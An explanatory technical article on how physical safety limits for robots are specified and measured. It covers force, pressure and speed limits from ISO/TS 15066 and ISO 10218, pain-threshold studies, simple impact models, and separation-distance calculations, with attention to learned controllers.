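# Physical safety limits for robots: how they are set, how violations are measured, and what the measurements say about learned controllers

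## What counts as a physical safety constraint

A physical safety constraint for a robot is a limit on something an instrument can measure while the robot runs, such as the force of a gripper on a cable, the speed of a hand, the torque in a joint, or the distance to the nearest person. Factories traditionally protected operators by keeping them out of a moving arm's work area. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), also called ISO/TS 15066, gave guidance for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, where the control system must keep speed and force within limits. ISO has since moved the specification's requirements into ISO 10218, its main industrial robot standard, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

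Engineers program most industrial robots step by step, but a growing number of robots run on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Nobody wrote that behaviour down, so checking whether such a robot stays within its limits mostly requires measuring what it does.

### From sensor to motor

A robot repeats the same loop many times a second. Sensors measure quantities such as joint angles and contact forces. A policy, the rule that maps these readings to commands, sets the next target for the hand. A low-level controller converts that target into joint torques, and the motors apply them. The arm moves and may touch something, and the sensors take new readings.

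He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, describe one such loop in enough detail to follow it through. Their simulated arm pushes a peg into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. Sixty times a second the policy receives 35 numbers, among them the position of the peg relative to the hole, the contact force along the hole's axis and the highest force the job allows. It returns eight: six for a small correction to the planned pose, one for how fast to advance, and one for the gain, which sets how strongly the low-level controller pulls the hand towards its target. That controller runs at 120 steps a second and computes an acceleration

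a = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

where x_d and v_d are the target pose and velocity, x and v the measured ones, K the gain and D the damping. It then scales the acceleration by the arm's inertia, converts the result into joint torques and adds the torque that carries the arm's own weight. The formula is that of a spring and a damper. The further the hand lies from its target, the harder the motors pull, and if a wall stands between the two, the pull becomes a push on the wall.

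A learned controller changes the policy and can leave the rest of the control loop alone. In a conventional system, an engineer writes the policy as a rule and can inspect it. He and Deng instead used a neural network, which they trained in 512 simultaneous copies of the simulated scene by reinforcement learning, a method that tries actions, scores them with a numerical reward and shifts the network towards actions that scored well. Engineers cannot tell from the network's weights how hard the arm will press in a situation nobody tried. The low-level controller stayed ordinary code, which is a common arrangement. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), found that learning methods for such tasks mostly output targets for pose, force or stiffness and seldom raw torques. Engineers can therefore put a limit between the network and the motors.

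### Writing the limit down

The usual notation comes from control theory. Write x for the state of the robot and its surroundings, u for the command, and g for a function that is zero exactly at the limit. The constraint is

g(x, u) ≤ 0

A negative value of g is the remaining margin, and a positive value at any moment is a constraint violation. For a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, g is the measured speed minus 0.25 m/s. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form, adds a term for random disturbances, and keeps the constraint separate from the cost function that describes the task. An explicit safety constraint specifies a physical quantity, a number and a unit, separately from the task goal, so someone with only the record of a run can work out whether the robot kept it.

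"Do not press too hard on the cable" fails that test, and repairing it takes several decisions. The quantity could be the contact force at right angles to the cable's surface. The place is the stretch of cable that the gripper may touch. For the number and unit, 5 N will do, a figure Zhang and colleagues use in an example of their own; in practice it would come from squeezing sample cables until they fail. Then there is the time window, say every force sample from first touch to release. The constraint now reads

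g = F_n(t) − 5 N ≤ 0, for every sample t between touch and release

where F_n is the force at right angles to the surface. Other windows are possible, and they give different constraints. An average over one second would let through a short spike that crushes the insulation. Zhang and colleagues recommend a force envelope over time, with bounds on the size of the force, on how fast it changes and on its impulse (force multiplied by duration), and with separate limits for fragile regions or for phases of the task.

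A force limit also has to specify the direction of the force it covers. The limit in He and Deng applies only to the component along the axis of the hole. A contact with 3 N along the axis and 6 N sideways has a total force of 6.7 N, yet it would satisfy a 5 N limit on the axial component. They also count only forces between the peg and the hole, which excludes the gripper's force on the peg. Both choices are reasonable for an insertion task, but a reader told only that the force limit is 5 N would misjudge what it covers.

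A designer may instead put the concern for force into the reward, as a penalty. He and Deng do this too, with two penalty terms that grow as the force nears the limit. Their published values imply that these terms subtract 2 points for one policy step spent exactly at the limit and about 3.8 for a step 5% above it. Completing the insertion adds 5. A run that exceeds the limit for a sixtieth of a second and finishes can therefore outscore a run that stays below the limit and times out. The reward is still a sound training signal, and He and Deng state that the penalty guarantees nothing. But the total score combines the penalty with other terms, so it does not show whether the robot exceeded the limit.

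An instruction such as "be gentle" is an even weaker specification because it sets no measurable limit. Two engineers with the same recording could disagree about whether the robot complied, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### Hard and soft limits

Brunke and colleagues sort constraints into three levels by how strictly they must hold. A hard constraint must hold at every time step. A probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability. With a soft constraint, the designer only encourages compliance, for instance through a penalty, or bounds the expected total of violations over a run.

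A probabilistic limit can apply to each time step or to the whole run, and the two are easy to confuse. Brunke and colleagues attach the probability to each time step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a version in which the system must stay in the safe set over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. An insertion in the tilted-hole task may last 25 seconds, or 1,500 policy steps. If each step stayed within the limit with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole run would stay within it with probability 0.999^1500, or about 22%. Real steps are not independent, because a high force tends to persist from one step to the next, so the true figure would probably be higher. The whole-run probability is what matters to a person standing next to the arm, and it cannot be calculated from the per-step probability alone.

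*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, because they need accurate models and can make the robot more cautious than necessary. Soft limits suit training in simulation, preferences that are not physical limits, and overshoots from which the system can recover. The review recommends combining the two, with penalties while the controller learns and a filter that corrects its commands once it runs. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most work on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, which leaves the system free to try any action, safe or not. A paper with "constraint" in its title may therefore describe a controller that can still exceed a limit in an individual contact.

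Whether a constraint is explicit is separate from whether it is hard. A 5 N limit on the cable is explicit, but it is soft if engineers check it only afterwards, from the recording.

### Limits on commands and limits on responses

How reliably a limit can be enforced depends largely on whether it applies to a command the computer sends or to a physical response it measures. The gain in He and Deng is a command. The policy can output any value from 1,400 to 1,700 in the controller's own units, but a particular job may allow only 1,500 to 1,600. If the policy outputs 1,650, the software substitutes 1,600 before the value reaches the controller. It does this on every step, however well the network is trained, so the limit on the gain holds exactly.

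The software cannot make a comparable substitution for the contact force. The force depends on the command, the error in the hand's position, the friction in the hole and the state of the contact, and it can be measured only once contact has happened. In the simulated trials, the arm completed 96.5% of insertions, but only 85.8% of trials were both complete and free of any force above the limit. Roughly one completed insertion in nine therefore broke the force limit, even though the gain stayed in range. The share of trials completed within the force limit dropped to 14.9% when He and Deng raised the friction beyond anything in training, and to 32.5% when they made the contact 25% stiffer. The gain stayed in range in these tests too, so a gain within its limit is little evidence that the force is within its own.

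A response limit may also be stricter than the task allows. At a limit of 5.5 N, below the range used in training, the robot exceeded the limit in every trial, although it still inserted the peg in most of them.

Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on inputs are typically hard in practice while limits on states may be soft, and the insertion results suggest why. A filter that predicts the force from a model can narrow the gap, but it depends on the model. When reading a safety claim, it helps to check whether the limited quantity is an input the controller sets or a state that results. A claim that the contact force stays below 9 N is much stronger than a claim that the controller caps its stiffness.

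### People, robot and workpiece

Safety limits protect people, the robot and the workpiece, using different quantities for each. Limits for people mainly cover the force and pressure on a body part, along with speed and distance; ISO/TS 15066 includes a table of conservative values based on the onset of pain. Limits on joint angles, joint speeds and motor torques protect the robot from overload and from striking itself. Limits for the workpiece are often much tighter, because an arm can ruin the part it holds with far less force than would overload its joints. In the insertion task, training used force limits of 6.5 to 9 N, and a separate guard ended a trial at 75 N. He and Deng do not count the guard as enforcement of the force limit, since it only keeps the simulation from reaching unreasonable states.

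When a robot touches a person, the outcome depends on the kind of contact. For example, an arm might move towards a person's hand at 0.25 m/s with an effective mass of 4 kg. Effective mass is the mass the robot presents at the point of contact, in the direction of motion. It differs from the weight on the data sheet because the joints let parts of the arm give way. Similarly, a door is easy to push at the handle but feels several times heavier near the hinges. The same robot can have an effective mass of 4 kg in one posture and more in another.

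A 4 kg robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s has a momentum of 4 × 0.25 = 1 kg·m/s and a kinetic energy of ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 J, about that of a 100-gram apple that has fallen 13 cm. The force of a collision depends on how quickly the arm stops. The average force is 50 N if it stops in 20 milliseconds and 200 N if it stops in 5 milliseconds, and the peak force is higher than the average in both cases. Soft skin or padding on the arm reduces the force by making the stop take longer.

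Contact is transient if the hand hangs free, so that it "can recoil or retract" from the moving robot, in the wording of ISO/TS 15066 that Certifico reproduces. If the arm can trap the hand against a table, the contact is quasi-static, and the force lasts for as long as the motors push. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots compares transient contact to a bump and quasi-static contact to a clamp, and says that people can take much more of a bump. A cap on motor torque limits the steady force on a trapped hand but does little to soften the initial impact, because the robot's moving mass already has momentum when it hits.

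A single collision can involve both a blow and a squeeze, as when a robot arm comes down on a hand resting on a bench. The research paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), named after the specification it examines, reports that the official definitions conflict logically, so assessors can classify the same collision differently and reach different judgements of its risk. ISO's draft document *Safety of machinery* makes a similar distinction for machines in general and calls one of the two categories "impulsive".

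Force alone also doesn't show how concentrated a load is, which is measured by pressure, or force divided by area. A push of 50 N through a flat 10 cm² pad gives 5 N/cm², while the same push through a 0.5 cm² bolt head gives 100 N/cm². The first is a nudge and the second may well hurt, but a force sensor would record the same number for both. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), which sets out test methods for contact between people and robots, therefore covers both force and pressure. It doesn't cover friction or shearing, so a rough edge that scrapes along a forearm needs a separate assessment.

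### Harmless plans and safe contacts

Some recent robots are controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Developers often test whether these models refuse dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues count such refusals as part of semantic safety, which means picking a harmless plan, for example by recognising a fragile object or choosing a sensible approach. They distinguish this from physical contact safety, which requires the executed contact to stay within limits on force, impulse, speed and region.

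A harmless plan can lead to harmful contact. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person tells the robot to wipe the table but not to press the cup, and the model misclassifies the cup as part of the table. The plan passes a check because wiping is allowed, and the arm then drives into the cup. This example also involves semantic safety, which by their definition includes recognising fragile objects. A more clearly physical failure can occur even when the model finds the cup and plans a path well clear of it. Suppose the tabletop is 10 mm higher than it is in the robot's map. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the sponge presses on the table with about 10 N more force than intended, and checking the plan would not reveal this.

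A robot can also stay within every contact limit and still do something dangerous. For example, it may touch everything with less than 5 N while putting a bottle of bleach in the refrigerator next to the milk. Nelson Shea raises a harder case in Control Design when she asks whether a robot with limited power and force is acceptable next to people if its job is to handle a knife. The arm's force limit is not enough to answer this, because a blade concentrates a small force on a very thin edge, and because the danger also comes from someone's decision to have the robot use a knife there.

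The two kinds of safety also need different evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that adding "do not exceed 5 N" to an instruction improves plans, but they know of no published study showing that such wording by itself reduces measured force violations on a real robot. The reported gains are in plans and refusals, or come from systems in which a low-level controller limits the force regardless of the instruction. To measure the wording's effect, an experimenter would have to hold that controller fixed, or remove it, and count violations with and without the wording.

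## Setting force and pressure limits for contact with people

A robot that works beside people will eventually touch one of them, so someone has to decide in advance how hard the contact may be. In industry, that person looks up a force limit and a pressure limit in a table. Working out which row applies and what the numbers mean takes more care than reading the limits.

### Finding the right row

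The engineer first lists the contacts that could happen. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, suggests the usual ones. A worker may reach into the work area by reflex, lean over it to watch, or grab a falling part. The arm, tool or workpiece may also bump into someone. For each contact, the engineer notes which part of the body the robot would touch and whether that part could move away. For the 4 kg arm from the earlier example, the quasi-static limits apply to a hand on a bench and the transient limits apply to a hand in mid-air.

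| Body region | Peak pressure, quasi-static | Force, quasi-static | Force, transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Forearm and wrist | 180–190 N/cm² | 160 N | 320 N |
| Chest | 120–170 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Face | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | no value |

These values come from the annex to the DGUV guide, which notes that ISO adopted them in ISO/TS 15066. The pressure limits vary within each body region. On the hand, for example, they range from 190 N/cm² on the back of the non-dominant hand to 300 N/cm² on the pad of the dominant forefinger. For transient contact, DGUV doubles both the force and pressure limits, except on the skull and face, for which it gives no transient values.

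A contact fails if it exceeds either limit, and the contact area largely decides which one it reaches first. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, an engineer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF and a trauma surgeon, describe the permitted force as a line that rises with the contact area A and then goes flat:

F_permitted = p_max · A for small areas, and F_max for larger ones

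The line bends at the contact area A = F_max/p_max. Pressure sets the limit for smaller contacts, and force sets it for larger ones. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the bend is at 140/190, or about 0.74 cm². A bolt head of 0.5 cm² is therefore limited by pressure, to 95 N, while a flat pad of 10 cm² may press with the full 140 N. This calculation assumes that the load spreads evenly over the contact, which it does not at an edge. Behrens and Pliske treat the area at the bend as unknown, so they want engineers to check both limits.

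When a contact exceeds the permitted force or pressure, DGUV advises first lowering the force and speed limits set on the robot. If the pressure is still too high, the designer has to change the hardware by using larger contact surfaces, padding or elastic grippers. DGUV also says the layout should keep the robot away from the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. If designers cannot rule out clamping, it should affect only the upper limbs.

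### Where the numbers come from

According to DGUV, the pressure limits come from a pain study at the University of Mainz, but the force limits do not. Summaries tend to blur this difference. Robotiq's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016), an introduction from a maker of robot grippers, credits both sets of limits to the Mainz study.

Before that study, German accident insurers used a recommendation that was based on a literature search and took injury as its criterion. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), the final report of the Mainz study, quotes the rule, which allowed a contact to load the skin and the tissue beneath it as long as it caused no bleeding wound, fracture or other lasting damage to the skeleton. The Mainz team set out to measure the point at which pressure starts to hurt, a much milder effect.

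DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes a study of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. The researchers tested 29 points on the body in three rounds. A machine called an algometer pushed a probe against the skin with steadily rising force, while a film on the probe recorded how the pressure was distributed. The subjects sat or stood with the tested point fixed in position and pressed a button when the pain began.

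Pain thresholds varied widely between subjects. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was a force of 15 N and a peak pressure of 66 N/cm², with 10th and 90th percentiles for pressure of 34 and 182 N/cm². On the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, the medians were 58 N and 185 N/cm². Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other subjects. Age made little difference within the range tested.

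The DGUV annex sets the pressure limit for each point on the body at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, the pressure by which three in four subjects had reported pain. The 110 N/cm² limit for the face is two thirds above the median and more than three times the pressure at which the most sensitive tenth felt pain. Robotiq describes the aim of the specification as contact without pain or injury, but a robot pressing exactly at the pressure limit would cause pain to most people in the Mainz sample.

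For the force limits, IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, evaluated 180 published sources to find the onset of injuries below grade 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale. The doubling for transient contact also comes from the literature, where DGUV found multipliers of at least two and usually more. The Mainz study covered only slow squeezing, so it could not have provided this multiplier.

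### Whether ISO/TS 15066 still stands

ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published, but it is no longer the main document on contact limits. ISO confirmed it in 2022 and now marks it for revision. Its content has gone into ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers complete applications. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who works on the ISO robotics committee, says the new edition covers power and force limiting, the distinction between quasi-static and transient contact, and limits for both pressure and force.

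The EU also published a reference to the new edition in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so authorities there presume that a machine built to it meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers. An engineer planning a new installation should therefore take the limits from the 2025 standard itself and treat copies of the 2016 table, including the excerpt above, as background.

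More changes are likely. ISO has been preparing the specification's successor, *Collaborative Safety*, since June 2025, and its first part will cover biomechanical thresholds and data. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that researchers have submitted newer measurements to the standards committees for the next revision.

### From a force limit to a speed

A limit in newtons does not tell a programmer how fast the arm may move. A simple model links the two. Treat the robot and the body part as two masses, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. If they approach each other at speed v, the energy available to squeeze the spring is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

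1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

At the moment of greatest compression the spring holds all of that energy. A spring squeezed to a force F stores F²/(2k), and setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk)

The DGUV test spring that represents a hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm. If a free hand has a mass of 0.6 kg, its reduced mass μ with the 4 kg arm is 0.52 kg. At 0.25 m/s, the peak force is then about 49 N, reached some 4 milliseconds after first touch. A hand pinned to the bench cannot move, so it acts like an infinitely heavy body. This raises the reduced mass to the arm's full 4 kg and the peak force to about 137 N.

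A free hand avoids most of the force because it is light enough to move away easily. Doubling the robot arm's effective mass from 4 to 8 kg raises the peak force only from 49 to 51 N on a free hand, but from 137 to 194 N on a pinned one. Making the robot lighter therefore helps most when the body part cannot move away.

Turned round, the formula gives a permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

With the transient limit of 280 N, the arm could approach a free hand at 1.4 m/s. For a pinned hand, the allowed speed depends on how the engineer reads the table. DGUV applies the quasi-static limit to the lasting force of a clamping contact and the transient limit to any short peak at its start. The arm may then move at 0.51 m/s, provided the motors push with no more than 140 N after the peak. If the 140 N limit also applies to the peak, the allowed speed is 0.26 m/s, and the example arm is 3 N below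 the limit. For a face that cannot move, with the same stiffness and a limit of 65 N, the speed drops to 0.12 m/s. At that speed, it may make more sense to keep the robot at a distance.

The v in the formula should be the highest speed that a safety function enforces. DGUV applies the same rule to physical tests, where limits on force or speed may count in the measurement only if they are safety functions. By the same logic, a learned controller that usually approaches hands slowly should not be assigned a lower v for that reason.

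Two omissions make the model too optimistic. It leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing during the impact. If they add a constant force F_m, the same energy balance gives a peak of

F = F_m + √(F_m² + v²μk)

and a push of 50 N raises the peak on the pinned hand from 137 to 196 N. The model also contains no contact area. The 137 N peak from the original example, spread evenly over the 0.5 cm² bolt head, amounts to 274 N/cm². That is above the quasi-static pressure limit for the back of the hand, although below the doubled value for a short peak. A sharp edge would concentrate the load further.

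The fixed stiffness probably errs in the other direction. In impact tests with a narrow probe, Behrens and Pliske measured a median force of 101 N and a median deformation of 6.0 mm at the onset of pain on the back of the dominant hand. Dividing the force by the deformation gives a stiffness of about 17 N/mm, less than a quarter of the standard 75 N/mm. At that stiffness, the 137 N peak would fall to about 65 N. The comparison is rough because a narrow probe sinks in more easily than a flat one and flesh stiffens as it compresses.

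No single number describes tissue of that kind well. IFA has since used the German pendulum data to derive biomechanical corridors, which are bands on a plot of force against deformation that show how a real body part responds to an impact. According to DGUV, the corridors are now the basis for a measuring device with human-like mechanical properties.

### Class I robots

ISO 10218-1:2025, the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, defines Class I robots, which are so weak that engineers can largely rely on the hardware for safety. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) examined the criteria in the final drafts. A Class I robot's moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool can reach at most 250 mm/s, and its arm can exert at most 50 N. The robot must meet all three limits at its full capability, without help from any safety function, so a badly trained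 controller cannot make it exceed them. ISO therefore accepts less reliable safety functions for these robots, at performance level b on a scale from a to e, while other industrial robots usually need d.

The 50 N figure comes from the Mainz data. The drafts set a minimum contact area of 0.5 cm², over which 50 N produces 100 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues report that both values are below the limits for the onset of pain anywhere on the body. They regard the small area as conservative because the Mainz probe had an area of 1.4 cm². However, they found 1 cm² elsewhere in the draft and asked for clarification. The speed of 250 mm/s matches the reduced speed that the standard sets for other robots.

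The reasoning holds for the 2016 table, because the table's lowest entries are 65 N and 110 N/cm², but it holds less well for individual people. Nine in ten Mainz subjects felt pain when the probe pressed on their chewing muscle with 26 N or less, about half the force a Class I robot may exert.

The 50 N force cap also describes clamping, and an impact can exceed it. In the mass-and-spring model, a 10 kg mass moving at 0.25 m/s would hit a pinned hand with a peak force of about 217 N. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the whole arm moves as fast as its tool. The peak is still below the hand's transient limit of 280 N, mainly because of the caps on mass and speed rather than the 50 N cap.

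### Pain or injury

Pain is a practical criterion because researchers can measure it on volunteers. A limit based on pain protects people from injury only if pain sets in first. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that it does in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

The evidence mostly supports these limits. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 N across body parts. The most the men could bear was roughly four times as much, from 90 to 430 N. Muttray and colleagues in Mainz recorded 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, although subjects could stop each measurement as soon as it hurt. The bruises appeared on the pelvis, thigh or calf of ten people, and only from the second round onwards, so repeated loading may cause bruises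 at forces that barely hurt. The team still judged the pain threshold a safe limit for clamping in healthy people.

Official documents differ on which criterion applies. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 allows no load beyond the onset of pain and no injury, however slight. DGUV's page on medical requirements allows an assessor to use either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, depending on the collision risk. It defines the onset of injury as swelling or a minor bruise.

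ISO took the force limits from injury data, yet people often read them as pain thresholds. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF compared them with the forces at which volunteers began to feel pain. For clamping, the researchers used the Mainz algometer with a broad foam pad. For impacts, they strapped the body part in place and swung a weighted pendulum at it, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds to keep them from bracing themselves. The table compares the 2016 limits with the third quartile of the forces at which pain began, the same statistic that ISO used for pressure.

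| Point on the body | Quasi-static limit | Measured pain, clamping | Transient limit | Measured pain, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the dominant hand | 140 N | 148 N | 280 N | 316 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 104 N | 320 N | 173 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 90 N | 280 N | 111 N |
| Chewing muscle | 65 N | 51 N | no value | 71 N |

The pain measurements support the limits for the back of the hand. On the breastbone, however, a robot could stay within the transient limit while striking with two and a half times the force by which three quarters of the measurements had reached pain. The limit therefore allows painful contact, but this does not make it unsafe, because a chest can take far more force than that before it is injured.

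The factor of two is also a poor general rule for pain. Compared with clamping, the measured force in impact was roughly twice as high on the back of the hand, about two thirds higher on the forearm muscle, and less than a quarter higher on the breastbone. Each figure in the table comes from 20 to 41 volunteers, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the ratio is much lower for the chest than for the hand.

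A separate problem is that the pressure limits may depend on how peak pressure was measured. Fraunhofer IFF repeated the clamping tests with a narrow probe on a control group of about ten people. At the chewing muscle, the median force at the onset of pain was 14 N, almost the same as in Mainz, but the median peak pressure was 26 N/cm², compared with 66 N/cm² in Mainz. Both teams used the same algometer and found similar forces, so the difference in pressure may come from the pressure film or from how each team processed its signal. If a robot test doesn't measure peak pressure the way Mainz did, comparing its result with the limit could be off by a factor of two or more.

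Robotics researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, approached the question from the other end, with serious injury. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, drove a lightweight arm into crash-test dummies at up to 2 m/s, using the facilities of the German automobile club ADAC. Their main measure was the head injury criterion from car safety:

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]^2.5

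Here a is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and the window lasts at most 36 milliseconds in the version used here. The power of 2.5 gives short, violent jolts far more weight than long, gentle ones. In car testing, a value of 650 corresponds to about a 5% chance of serious head injury. The lightweight arm produced values of about 25 or less. After further tests with heavy industrial robots, the team concluded that, by this criterion, a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 m/s poses little danger to a head that is free to move. This conclusion does not apply to a clamped head, and the team warned that even a light robot can seriously injure someone it traps.

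These results are compatible with the contact limits. If the example arm (4 kg at 0.25 m/s) hits a forehead, the mass-and-spring model predicts a peak force of about 141 N, using DGUV's forehead stiffness of 150 N/mm and a head mass of about 4.5 kg. That exceeds the 130 N limit for the forehead, but the head injury criterion for the same blow is below 1. The blow may well hurt but is very unlikely to injure the brain. A low head injury value therefore does not prove that a robot may touch people, because it rules out a far worse outcome than the one the contact limits address.

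### Whose pain

All of these thresholds come from fairly robust adults. The Mainz subjects were healthy and of working age, and Muttray and colleagues caution that the results do not readily carry over to people who are ill. The Fraunhofer physicians excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. The Korean studies with 90 and 40 subjects included only men, and among the Mainz subjects, men had higher thresholds than women. Body weight may also matter. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites earlier work in which obese people had significantly lower thresholds.

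The neck and head limits have the least evidence behind them. The physicians advising Fraunhofer IFF excluded the neck muscle from all tests because a load there could reach nerves that control vital functions and make the subject lose consciousness. The transient limit for the neck is therefore still based on the general factor of two. ISO has avoided the problem in its draft report on contact with machinery in general by giving limits only for the shoulders and the body regions below them.

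None of these studies tested children or people well past retirement age, so the finding that age made little difference between 18 and 66 can't be extended to a toddler's hand or an 85-year-old's skin and bones. ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes consumer products, healthcare and service robots open to the public, along with the hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access to an industrial robot. A company that builds a household robot can use the same method, but it would need new measurements, or a much larger margin, before applying the 140 N limit to a child's hand.

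## Setting limits on distance, motion and load

Contact limits are enough only where a robot may touch people and can work at a useful speed within those limits. If the arm carries a blade, or if the permitted speed is too low for the job, the engineer sets a minimum distance between the robot and people instead. Other limits protect the arm and whatever it handles.

### Keeping a safe distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe it as a job for observer systems outside the robot, built into the work cell. The limit is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 adds up six terms:

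S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

A person moving at speed v_h covers the distance S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s) during the system's reaction time T_r and the robot's stopping time T_s. The robot, moving at speed v_r, travels S_r = v_r·T_r before it begins to brake and S_s while braking to a stop. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

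Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is approaching at 1 m/s. Once the robot starts braking, it stops in 0.3 s and travels 0.15 m. The table compares a system that reacts in 0.1 s with one that reacts in 0.3 s and locates people less precisely.

| Term | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.3 s, less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, S_r | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
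| Stopping distance, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance, C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors, Z_d + Z_r | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.81 m |

In the faster system, the person covers 0.64 m and the robot 0.25 m before the robot stops. The remaining 0.30 m is the allowance for reach and measurement error. Every extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because both keep moving during that time. A position error adds only the length of the error itself.

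The reaction time must be the longest that can occur. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* applies this to neural networks that locate people, because the functional safety standards require worst-case execution times and an allowance for hardware faults. If a network usually takes 50 ms but sometimes takes 300 ms, the reaction time must include the full 300 ms.

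Published separation distances are hard to compare because researchers fill in the formula differently. The usual walking speed is 1.6 m/s, but *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. In the example above, that would shorten the distance from 1.19 to 0.87 m. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used half the robot's top speed because the robot slows down while stopping. Halving is reasonable for the braking phase, but the robot still moves at full speed during the reaction time. The deep-learning framework leaves out the stopping distance because it is meant to avoid stops.

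The robot's position error is also much smaller than the person's. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, the robot's is typically about 0.1 mm, which is negligible. The person's comes from coarse scanner resolution, errors in aligning several scans, and dividing space into small cubes for processing. For light curtains, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the intrusion allowance as C = 8(d − 14), where d is the smallest object the curtain reliably detects and both lengths are in millimetres. If d is 39 mm, C is 200 mm, which is the 0.2 m in the example.

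In the same humanoid study, the robot's stopping time varies with its balance controller and with where it is in its stride. A walking robot cannot stop by cutting its motors, because it would fall over. The study could therefore only bound the separation distance using the longest stop it measured, and it does not claim a certified value.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, made the annex on separation distance normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The annex with the force and pressure limits is informative, meaning it is guidance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists "separation distance" among the terms that the new ISO 10218-1 defines for the first time.

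### From a distance to a speed

A system that checks only the current distance can react too late. If the example robot begins to stop only when the person is 0.5 m away, they collide about 0.2 s later, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.67 m/s. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore predicts the smallest distance over the whole stop. This minimum can occur before the robot has fully stopped. For example, if a person walks away from a faster robot, the gap is smallest when the robot has slowed to the person's speed.

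The formula can also give a permitted speed for each distance. If the example robot always brakes at the same rate, its stopping time grows in proportion to its speed v, and the terms add up to

S_p = 0.46 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs 0.79 m, and at 0.25 m/s it needs 0.61 m. Below 0.46 m it may not move at all.

Many systems approximate this curve with two zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows linearly with the person's distance as they cross it, and stops once they enter the protective field. With the example numbers, a linear ramp from zero speed at 0.46 m to full speed at 1.19 m never allows a higher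 speed than the formula does.

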